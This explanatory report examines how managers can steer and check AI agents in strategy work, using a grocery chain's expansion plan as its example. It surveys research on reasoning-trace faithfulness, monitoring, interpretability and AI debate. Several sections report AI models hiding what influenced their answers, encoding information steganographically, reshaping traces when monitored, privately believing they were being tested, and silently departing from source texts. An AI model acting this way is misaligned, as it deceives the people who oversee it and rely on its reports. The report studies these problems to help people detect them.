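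Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. These tasks had a way to score every answer, which the border plan lacks. The method also relies on the agent's own probabilities. If the agent never considers that sales could come from the border stores, it will calculate that the loyalty-card question is worth nothing.

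The timing of information also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the work. On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned a missing part of the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as high as with complete instructions, while learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%.

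The pattern was weaker elsewhere. In software repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. In simulated office work, the timing of information about the goal made no clear difference. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the software results contradict this.

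Agents often asked questions too late or not at all. In 100 office sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Their first questions came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. Newer models may do better, but the head of strategy would be wise to have the agent ask its questions before the work starts.

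Agents could also learn which questions they can skip. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) collected 8,103 user preferences about what a scientific research agent should do next, and studied how well language models could predict them. An agent that predicted these preferences accurately would need to interrupt the user less often. In the grocery chain, though, an agent that accurately predicted what the chief executive wants could still be wrong about what the owners want.

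### Rerunning the work with different assumptions

Four of the 12 people in a user study of Magentic-UI wanted to change an earlier step and rerun the work from there. Cocoa allows this. *PaperClaw* (2026) describes a system for writing research papers that reruns only the stages affected by a user's feedback.

Rerunning can also show how much a recommendation depends on one assumption. In the example above, leasing stops being worthwhile if the chance that most sales are additional falls below about 55%. The agent's estimate was 60%, so a slightly lower one would reverse the recommendation. If leasing were worthwhile at anything above 20%, the board could rely on a much rougher estimate.

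A real analysis takes more than one line of arithmetic, so the head of strategy could instead tell the agents to assume that 10%, 30% or 50% of the new stores' sales come from the border stores, and run the analysis several times for each. If the recommendation changes between 30% and 50%, the finance team knows to estimate that share more precisely.

Rerunning only the affected stages takes less computation than starting over, but it can leave old figures in place, as can happen in Hippo's unedited nodes. Starting over avoids this and makes the agent less likely to stay anchored to the earlier question. Even with a full rerun, changing one assumption at a time can miss dangerous combinations, such as a price war in the same year as a rent increase.

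### Simulating hundreds of futures

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), which the research organisation published in February, imagines a tool that would vary many assumptions at once. It calls the idea "scenario planning on tap". At present, scenario planning usually requires workshops and a lot of experts' time. For the border plan, the proposed tool would work roughly as follows:

1. The head of strategy describes the situation and the plan to lease ten sites.
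2. The tool asks about details of the set-up. For each one, the head of strategy can choose an option, write their own or leave it open as something to explore. They might fix the five-year payback limit and leave the exchange rate open.
3. The tool identifies the main actors and forces, such as local competitors, suppliers and consumer spending, and does background research on them.
4. It moves forward in time. Language models decide what each actor does, as in a role-playing game, and a "game master" system judges the effects.
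5. It repeats the simulation hundreds of times and looks for patterns.
6. It reports how often each outcome occurred and the "hinge points" that made the difference. The head of strategy can then ask "what if" questions, such as what happens if the chain opens only two stores.

Suppose the new stores fail in most simulations where a competitor cuts prices in the first year, and succeed in most of the others. The board could then study that competitor's finances or negotiate leases it can leave early. The head of strategy would have to read only a few simulations, perhaps one success and one failure that began the same way.

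Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible and could be useful just by making people consider more possibilities. But it has serious doubts about validation, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Developers could test the tool on historical cases, check it for consistency or compare it with expert judgement, but none of these would fully show whether it had captured how the world works or only written coherent stories. Forethought also warns that a bias in the game master would distort everything that followed.

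Running more simulations wouldn't remove such a bias. If the game master underestimates how hard local competitors will fight, it will probably do so in all 500 runs. The board shouldn't treat a result such as "the stores succeed in 70% of simulations" as a 70% chance of success without evidence that the simulator's past percentages were about right. Forethought says that people who trust these tools too much could make badly calibrated decisions, and wants developers to publish where the tools perform well and poorly.

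### Steering the process or judging the result

The alternative to steering is to let the AI finish and then judge the result. OpenAI's agents wrote their proof in a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, could verify. Writing and checking this version took another 17 hours, but nobody had to read 130 billion tokens to know that the proof was correct. Carlini also let his agents work unsupervised and put most of his effort into tests for the compiler.

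Carlini says the test that checks the agents' work in this approach must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Even with extensive tests, Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified, because it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

No test of that kind exists for the border plan, but the board could look at the AI's track record. The head of strategy could have the AI make 50 forecasts that the chain can check within three months, such as next month's sales at the border stores or the rents that landlords will quote. The finance team could make the same forecasts. If the AI did clearly better, the board would have a reason to trust its figures without following every step. AI outperformed people in Smelser's tournament on technology ventures, so managers shouldn't assume they would forecast better than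 the AI.

An AI with a good record on three-month forecasts may not be as reliable on a decision whose results take four years to appear. Forethought hopes we could use the parts of a scenario that come true to judge how far to trust the rest, but this works only if predicting both takes the same skills. Track records also go out of date when companies replace their models. OpenAI, for example, switched its agents to a newer version of its model partway through the Navier–Stokes effort.

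Keeping a person in the loop slows the work and limits its scale. An eight-hour run that stops at five checkpoints and waits overnight for an answer each time will take most of a week. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Human involvement may also reduce accuracy if the person's judgement is worse than the AI's, as it was for the alarm plan.

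PaperClaw's small comparison suggests that people might do best to step in only when a run goes wrong. One paper written with human guidance and one written without it both scored 7.0 overall, while an autonomous draft that stalled before producing any results scored 3.0. The evidence is weak because the papers were on different topics. A manager can recognise a stalled run more easily than a polished report built on a false assumption.

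Letting the AI finish without intervening means losing the chance to correct a mistaken goal early, when correcting it takes little work. The managers may also understand less about why the plan should work, which they will need to know if a competitor cuts prices in the second year. The board can use a track record to estimate how often the system is right, but not to determine whether it is wrong about the border plan. The owners would still have to decide for themselves, before the agents started, whether five years is too long to wait for their money.

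## Does the displayed reasoning show what produced the answer?

The head of strategy reads that the AI recommends leasing ten sites and wants to know why. Depending on the product, the reasoning on the screen may be one of three things:

- the raw trace
- a summary of that trace
- a later explanation, which the model writes when the user asks "Why did you recommend leasing?"

A later explanation may have little connection to the original reasoning, because the model can only work from the text it still receives. According to DeepSeek's developer guide *Thinking Mode*, the company's V4 models usually don't receive their reasoning from earlier turns. If the head of strategy asks one of these models in the next message why it preferred leasing, the model receives the question and its own recommendation but not the trace, so it has to come up with reasons that fit the recommendation.

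Those reasons can still be useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a test of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, who concluded that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. But such an explanation may still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

### What the leading products show

The largest American AI companies don't show customers the raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns it for Claude. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newest Claude models hide it unless a developer asks for it. OpenAI also returns summaries only on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini 2.5 and 3. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its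 full thinking, while Claude 4 models return summaries.

DeepSeek still returns the full text of its reasoning. So does gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

These documents describe the interfaces that developers use to build tools such as Hippo. The table also shows what happens if a tool tries to send edited reasoning back.

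| Product | Reasoning text it returns | What happens to an edited trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | A summary, or nothing | Developers must return the reasoning unchanged; the interface ignores text they add to a hidden block |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | A summary, on request | Developers can't read or edit the encrypted reasoning; if they edit earlier messages, the interface drops the reasoning that followed |
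| Gemini 2.5 and 3 (Google) | A summary, on request | Developers who manage the history themselves must return the reasoning unchanged |
| V4 (DeepSeek) | The full text | The interface ignores it in later turns, unless the request involves tools |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | The full text | Whoever runs the model controls the text it receives |

Davies and Bearman give two reasons for keeping traces private. Competitors could train their own models on them, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

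A summary is easier to read, but the user can't check what it leaves out. If Claude considered a franchise partner and dismissed the idea in one line, the summary might not mention it. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but that dismissed idea may be the one the head of strategy most needs to see. The user can ask Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, but several recent versions may refuse. Tools can also add another layer of processing. Hippo, for example, uses a second model to reorganise the trace into a tree.

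Recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls during long tasks. Anthropic says the model writes these for the person watching rather than as reasoning, and the user receives a summary of each update. If the grocery chain's agents work overnight, the updates may be a good guide to what the agents did, but they don't record why.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Davies and Bearman list three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, and researchers need a separate test for each.

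The model may settle on an answer and then write reasons to fit it. To detect this, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and an accurate trace should show that. The head of strategy could try this by adding "The chief executive is keen on leasing" to the prompt. If the recommendation changes from refurbishment to leasing, but the trace covers only rents and shoppers, then the trace has left out something that mattered. The head of strategy would need to run each version several times to rule out chance.

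The best-known hint study is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models disclosed their use of hints less often on a harder set of questions, which suggests that displayed reasoning may be a poor guide to what produced the answer in strategy work.

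Alternatively, the model may need to write something to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by cutting steps, inserting mistakes or replacing text, then checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments of this kind on Claude models. Suppose a trace calculates a payback period of five years in step 6. If the model gives the same recommendation after someone deletes that step or changes five years to fifteen, step 6 probably had little effect on the recommendation.

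Finally, the model may hide information in its choice or order of words, which is called steganography. To test for this, researchers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, it was relying partly on the exact wording. A summary would lose that information too, because it rewords everything.

Before reasoning models appeared, experiments in 2023 had already shown that step-by-step explanations often justified an answer after the fact, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). *Lie to Me* cites a test in which R1 and two other early reasoning models gave substantially more faithful explanations than comparable models without reasoning, although the test used only one kind of hint.

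### What a failed hint test means

A trace can fail a hint test and still be partly accurate. For example, a model might not mention the chief executive's preference but accurately describe how it compared the rents. In 2025, Von Arx and Deng of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that traces may be highly informative even when they are unfaithful in this sense.

Some traces may also be more informative because the task is difficult. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate results, readers can inspect those results. Emmons and colleagues, whom Davies and Bearman cite, found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need the written reasoning to do the task. By contrast, a model given a hint in a quiz can pick up the answer without writing anything. For the border plan, a long cash-flow calculation in the trace is therefore better evidence of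 what the model did than the paragraph explaining why growth is worth the risk.

The measured size of the problem also depends on the test. A program usually decides whether each of thousands of traces "admits" using a hint, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that results depend on which program is used. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), faithfulness depended on how a cue about someone's preferences reached the model. A chief executive's wishes might reach an AI through the prompt, an uploaded memo or an old email, and the model may acknowledge them when they come from one of these sources but not another.

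It also matters which text researchers check, because an admission could appear in the reasoning trace but not in the final answer, where most people would look for it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the thinking of open-weight models, which anyone can download, diverges from their final answers.

### Measurements on newer models

Models released in the autumn of 2026 can do more than earlier ones without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its trace. Astra can complete many more tasks without a trace, and in some scenarios its traces were less faithful than those of an earlier model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models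 at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

This weakens the argument that hard problems force a model to show its work. A newer model might do a calculation internally that an earlier model had to write out, so only the result would appear in the trace.

Not every measurement is getting worse. Anthropic consistently finds unfaithful thinking in its own evaluations, but less often in its more powerful models. Google says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. Companies also measure how well a model can deliberately reshape its trace when it knows someone is monitoring it, though a model that can do this won't necessarily do it. This ability rose substantially in GPT-6 Astra and slightly in Claude Mythos 5.1, but not in Gemini 4 Argon after Google adjusted for trace length.

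Most of these results come from the companies themselves, and each company uses different tests. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three publishes results covering all the ways a trace can be unfaithful. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access to raw traces, since outsiders can't repeat the tests without them.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports an independent experiment on 16 models. The researchers removed steps one at a time and counted how often this changed the answer. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In a ten-step argument, the user could therefore delete any one of eight or nine steps and get the same answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, 74–88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on a set of medical questions.

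The low figures partly reflect the tasks, which included judging whether a text was positive or negative and solving school maths problems. A good model can often do these without working through steps, in which case any steps it writes don't affect the answer. Removing steps one at a time also misses the effect of repeated reasons. If a trace mentions the high rents in steps 3 and 7, deleting either step would leave the answer unchanged, even if the rents determined it. Since OpenAI doesn't return o4-mini's raw trace, the steps in the experiment were presumably written in its visible response.

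*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean sticking to a source text. It tested three models on source texts they might be inclined to override. Claude Sonnet's traces openly justified the override, by arguing that the source was misinformation, in 65.1% of all cases and 96.7% of those on safety and social topics. When GPT-4o went wrong, its trace usually discussed the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the content. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its traces classed as faithful. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are old models by now, but open overrides and unmentioned departures call for different checks.

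Suppose the head of strategy asks an AI to summarise a consultant's report that urges the chain to become a bare-bones discounter. Romasanta and colleagues found that models tend to favour differentiation, so the AI might soften the advice. If the AI argues in its trace that the consultant is wrong, a reader who remembers the request will notice that it is evaluating the report instead of summarising it. But the AI might also soften the advice without mentioning it in the trace, and the head of strategy would then have to compare the summary with the report to find out.

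### Why editing an unfaithful trace can still work

A language model generates each word from the text before it, including its own reasoning trace. The trace is therefore an input to the answer, whether or not it accurately records how the model would otherwise have reached that answer. Tools such as Hippo and Vis-CoT rely on the trace being an input.

Suppose the AI recommended ten sites mainly because a memo from the chief executive favoured growth, but its trace discussed only the foreign shoppers. The trace is then a poor record of what produced the answer. The head of strategy edits it to say that half of the expected sales would come from the chain's own border stores. The model processes that figure before it answers again, and may well recommend two sites. If repeated runs gave similar results, that would be good evidence that the edit had an effect. It would not show that the old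 sales figure had produced the first recommendation, and the memo could still be biasing the new plan towards more stores than the figures justify.

An edit's effect probably depends on what it adds. The step-removal experiment suggests that many deletions won't change the answer, because the model can work out the missing step again from the question. Adding the chain's loyalty-card data should matter more than removing a weak sentence, since the model can't work out that data on its own.

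We have less evidence about edits that people make themselves. An automated agent wrote most of the corrections that Zhou and colleagues tested. People gave the feedback in Schröppel's experiment. But when the model still got the answer wrong, we can't tell whether the feedback was unhelpful or the model failed to use good feedback.

A user can find out more by making an edit whose consequences are easy to calculate. For example, if the new stores are expected to sell €40 million a year and the user adds that half of those sales would be taken from the border stores, the next answer should show €20 million in additional sales. If it still shows €40 million, the edit has failed. If it shows €20 million but keeps the old payback period, the edit has changed only part of the analysis.

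Users make mistakes too, so an edit shouldn't always succeed. If a model recalculates a figure and finds that the user's version is wrong, it should keep its own figure but also tell the user, as Glassbox prompts it to do.

### Edits that never reach the model

With the most widely used American models, the user can't edit the trace. Hippo placed the edited text where DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would go, but a tool built on Claude, GPT-6.2 or Gemini has to put the correction in an ordinary message. If such a tool displays a summary with an "edit" button, the user may think they are changing the model's reasoning when they are only adding a comment to the conversation.

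The hidden reasoning can also preserve old mistakes. Recent Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models keep their reasoning from earlier turns by default. Suppose the head of strategy corrects the supplier prices on Tuesday. The model receives the correction along with Monday's reasoning, which used the old prices. It may well handle this correctly, but nobody at the chain can read the hidden reasoning to find the old figures or edit it to remove them.

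The effect of rewriting Monday's message instead depends on the product. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface removes any reasoning that came after the edited text. This is partly a safeguard against competitors copying the model, but it also removes conclusions based on the old prices. On the newest Claude models, the request may return an error. The simplest solution on any of these products is to start a new conversation with the corrected figures and without the old summary.

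### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can also look for influences that the trace doesn't mention. Inside a model, words become long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to activity in the brain. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to translate activations into ordinary language using two copies of the model:

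1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The numbers are harder to reconstruct from a description that leaves out important information, so training pushes the first copy to include it. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models.

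Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was taking a test but didn't say so. They supported these findings with other methods. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions indicated such a belief on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. A hint test can find this kind of influence only if researchers have already thought of the hint.

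The descriptions also revealed things the model had inferred about its users, such as their occupation. For the border plan, they might show that the AI had assumed the head of strategy wanted to expand. That would be a good reason to ask for the case against expansion, even if the trace looked neutral.

Other tools extract simpler information. The Jacobian lens identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present early results for an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. Such a tool might detect that a model had represented the idea of new stores taking sales from old ones without writing it down. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Park and colleagues trained two simple detectors on a model's activations, one to read the correct answer to a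 quiz question and the other to read the answer the model would choose. Strategy teams couldn't easily train the first kind, because they have no collection of past decisions with known correct answers.

The translations have some of the same problems as traces. They are fluent text from a language model, and *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that they can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the model they come from. The post recommends checking even repeated themes independently before treating them as findings. It also cautions that if companies rewarded models for harmless-looking translations, the models might learn to satisfy the reader.

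In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less effort into explaining models completely and more into safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

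The grocery chain couldn't use such methods on Claude, since customers don't receive its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions of their translator for popular open models, and a developer could build these versions into a strategy tool. Until such a tool exists, if the head of strategy suspects that the chief executive's memo is shaping the advice, the easiest check is to remove the memo and run the analysis again.

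## Does seeing the reasoning help people catch mistakes?

Suppose an AI's reasoning trace for the border plan gives a payback period of four years in one step and six in another. The head of strategy can catch that mistake even if the trace doesn't accurately show how the AI reached its recommendation. But a trace can also mislead. Conklin and North cite research in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones persuasive. To find out which effect is larger, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and count how many of each they accept.

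### Measuring appropriate reliance

Suppose the AI gives the grocery chain's finance team 20 figures for the budget, ten of them wrong. The team accepts 12 figures, of which eight are right. Three measures describe how well it did:

- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right: 8 out of 12, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of right answers that people accept: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong: 4 out of 12, or 33%. It always equals 100% minus precision.

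Describing reliance properly takes at least two numbers. Suppose a team receives 20 figures for a budget, and half of them are right. If the team accepted all 20, it would have perfect recall, but half of its budget would be wrong. If it accepted only one figure, which happened to be right, it would have no false trust but would have rejected nine good figures. Accuracy is the share of all answers that people judge correctly, so a team that accepted eight of the right figures and rejected six of the wrong ones would score 70%. This measure treats accepting a wrong figure and rejecting a good one as equally bad, which they rarely are.

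### Do traces inform people or only persuade them?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used these measures to compare kinds of explanation. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

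There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted (recall) | Precision | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) | Accuracy |
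|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 57.9% | 55% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 55.4% | 52% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 56.2% | 58% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 59.1% | 47% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The derived column comes from the recall and precision figures. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw the answer alone would accept about 61 of the right ones. If those 61 are 53.3% of everything they accept, they accept about 114 answers, and about 53 are wrong. The rates that Palod and colleagues report directly differ slightly from the derived ones.

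Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because both make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. This partly fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about four or five. It doesn't fit the trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, and of wrong answers by two points on the derived figures and not at all on the reported ones. The researchers also write that traces significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their own results it fell from 47.3% to 41.9%.

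People were equally accurate with the trace and with the two-sided arguments, but those who saw the trace accepted more wrong answers, and those who saw the arguments rejected more right ones.

The statistical tests don't show whether seeing the trace helped. Palod and colleagues compared each of the other groups with the two-sided group. People who saw only the answer were significantly less accurate (p = 0.032), and people who saw the one-sided argument accepted significantly more wrong answers (p = 0.017). The trace group didn't differ significantly from the two-sided group in accuracy or in how often people accepted right or wrong answers. They didn't test the trace group against the answer-alone group, so we don't know whether the trace's apparent benefit was due to chance. Even the advantage of two-sided arguments over the answer alone is uncertain, because a simpler calculation in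 the same paper gives a difference in accuracy anywhere from 2.6 points worse to 17 points better.

A strategy team's choice between a trace and two-sided arguments should also depend on how often the AI is wrong. The researchers selected R1's answers so that half were wrong, whereas a current model would get most of these problems right. Suppose only 10 answers in 100 are wrong, and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates that Palod and colleagues report. Two-sided arguments would then lead people to reject less than one more wrong answer than the trace would, but about seven more right ones. They would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true of a demand forecast on which ten leases depend, but probably not of a customs timetable.

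In that example, people would judge 72 of the 100 answers correctly with the trace and 66 with two-sided arguments. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 90 correctly. People would presumably accept more answers if they knew the AI was usually right.

### Feeling that an explanation helped

Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, 72% of the two-sided ones and 57% of the traces. Yet R1 had produced the traces while working on the problem, whereas a different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

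People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). Palod and colleagues explain that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning. A tool that tidies up the reasoning before showing it could remove that warning. This might be why people did slightly worse with the summary than with the full trace, although that difference could be due to chance.

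The two-sided arguments may have worked in a similar way. In one example from the paper, R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the argument against its answer listed slips that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that R1 had made any of them. A reader could reasonably take such a weak objection as a sign that the answer was right. Similarly, if the head of strategy asks for the case against ten sites and gets only "demand could be lower than expected", that is mildly reassuring, whereas a specific objection such as "half of these shoppers already buy from you" is a reason to stop.

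Prior knowledge also mattered. People who said they knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, more than with any explanation. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time did best with two-sided arguments, judging 64% correctly, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. These subgroups are small, but the pattern is plausible, since the chain's property manager, for example, can judge a rent figure without reading a long explanation.

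People who can look things up may not have to rely on the trace to judge an answer. *When the Chain Breaks* asked people how they diagnosed errors in traces, and some said they searched the web for a step or compared it with what they knew. Palod and colleagues deliberately studied people who couldn't check the answer. The finance team can phone a supplier, so a trace may be most useful to them as a list of things to check.

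### Missing steps are the hardest errors to spot

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied which errors people notice in an AI's reasoning. In the 2026 version, 800 people each read one AI judgment about whether the behaviour in a picture and short description was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning. The researchers left some of it unchanged and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

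The table shows how many people said there was an error. The last two columns separate verdicts that matched the label in the researchers' dataset from verdicts that didn't. The label reflects what most human annotators thought.

| Reasoning | All verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 4% | 27% |
| Step removed | 39% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction added | 69% | 55% | 82% |
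| Detail invented | 66% | 51% | 78% |

People flagged 39% of missing steps but also 16% of texts with nothing wrong, so the true detection rate is probably below 39%.

The verdict strongly affected how often people reported errors. When it didn't match the label, more than a quarter of people reported an error in clean reasoning. They also flagged more of the real errors, but they were no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. For missing steps, people flagged flawed reasoning more often than clean reasoning by 27 points when the verdict matched and 21 when it didn't. Disliking a conclusion apparently made people more willing to report errors. In the grocery chain, the home-store managers would probably find faults in the case for ten foreign sites even if there were none, while the chief executive might find none in the same text.

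An analyst who reads carefully will notice a contradiction between two payback periods, and one phone call will expose an invented supplier quote. Omissions matter most in strategy work because they leave the reader with no statements to compare and no claim to look up. Every sentence in the case for ten sites could be true and consistent with the others, and the case could still leave out the sales that the border stores will lose.

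The experiment may even have been easier than the real task, because participants had all the evidence (the picture and the description) in front of them. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removed steps may have seemed too obvious to mention, and filling in an obvious step isn't really a mistake.

People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as people did when its reasoning had no errors, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. People who spotted an error gave an average rating of 1.99. When a step was missing, 27.5% of people both failed to notice and reported high agreement or trust. This happened about half as often when the reasoning included contradictions or invented content.

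People reported fewer errors when the text sounded confident. They reported an error in 50% of texts with cautious wording such as "might" and "perhaps", 47% with the original wording, and 41% with phrases such as "without doubt". These averages appear to include texts without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest when the error was a missing step. The confident wording didn't change how much people said they trusted the system. Before circulating the border analysis, the head of strategy could therefore ask for a version without words such as "clearly".

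An error in the reasoning doesn't prove that the conclusion is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, in tests of models trained on school maths, 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning traces. If the finance team finds a bad step in the payback calculation, it should redo the calculation before dropping the plan.

### Asking another AI to check

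Park and colleagues gave the same task to six AI models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had the most trouble with missing steps, catching 30–68% of them, compared with 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of inventions.

The share of missing steps found depended heavily on the wording of the request. It was 31% with a general question about errors and 79% with a prompt describing the different types of error. The false alarm rate was 20% for both. A prompt specifically about missing steps raised the share found to 90%, but it also led to false alarms on half of the clean texts.

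For a decision as large as the border plan, the last prompt may be the best choice, since an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. The head of strategy could ask a second model, "What assumptions does this plan depend on that the analysis never mentions?" The second model would need the relevant facts, which the checkers in the experiment had.

### Two AIs argue before a human judge

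In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote the arguments both for and against each answer. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. The aim is to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

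Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues to a judge for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer to that judge. An ordinary chatbot is less dangerous than this comparison suggests, because it isn't told to defend a wrong answer half the time, but consultancy shows what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

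In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to test both debate and a single adviser with 68 people, who judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The AIs cited sources, and the judges could ask questions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The single adviser strongly influenced people toward both right and wrong answers. When people started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for a wrong one, only 49% kept their answer.

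Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, though not by much in absolute terms. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people are and whether they turn out to be right. Lower is better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than if they had always said "50%".

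The newest results, from October 2026, support the same conclusion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether scientists have made mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Across five experiments, 507 people each made one judgment. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

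The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to the average. Two other groups read the same kind of debate but started close to 50%. They gained 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. Debate probably helps, but by less than the headline figure.

Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining several people's votes. When they gave more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. A board could copy this by having directors read both sides and write down their vote and how confident they are before the meeting. The directors should still talk, because they may know different things, whereas the people in the experiment had all read the same text.

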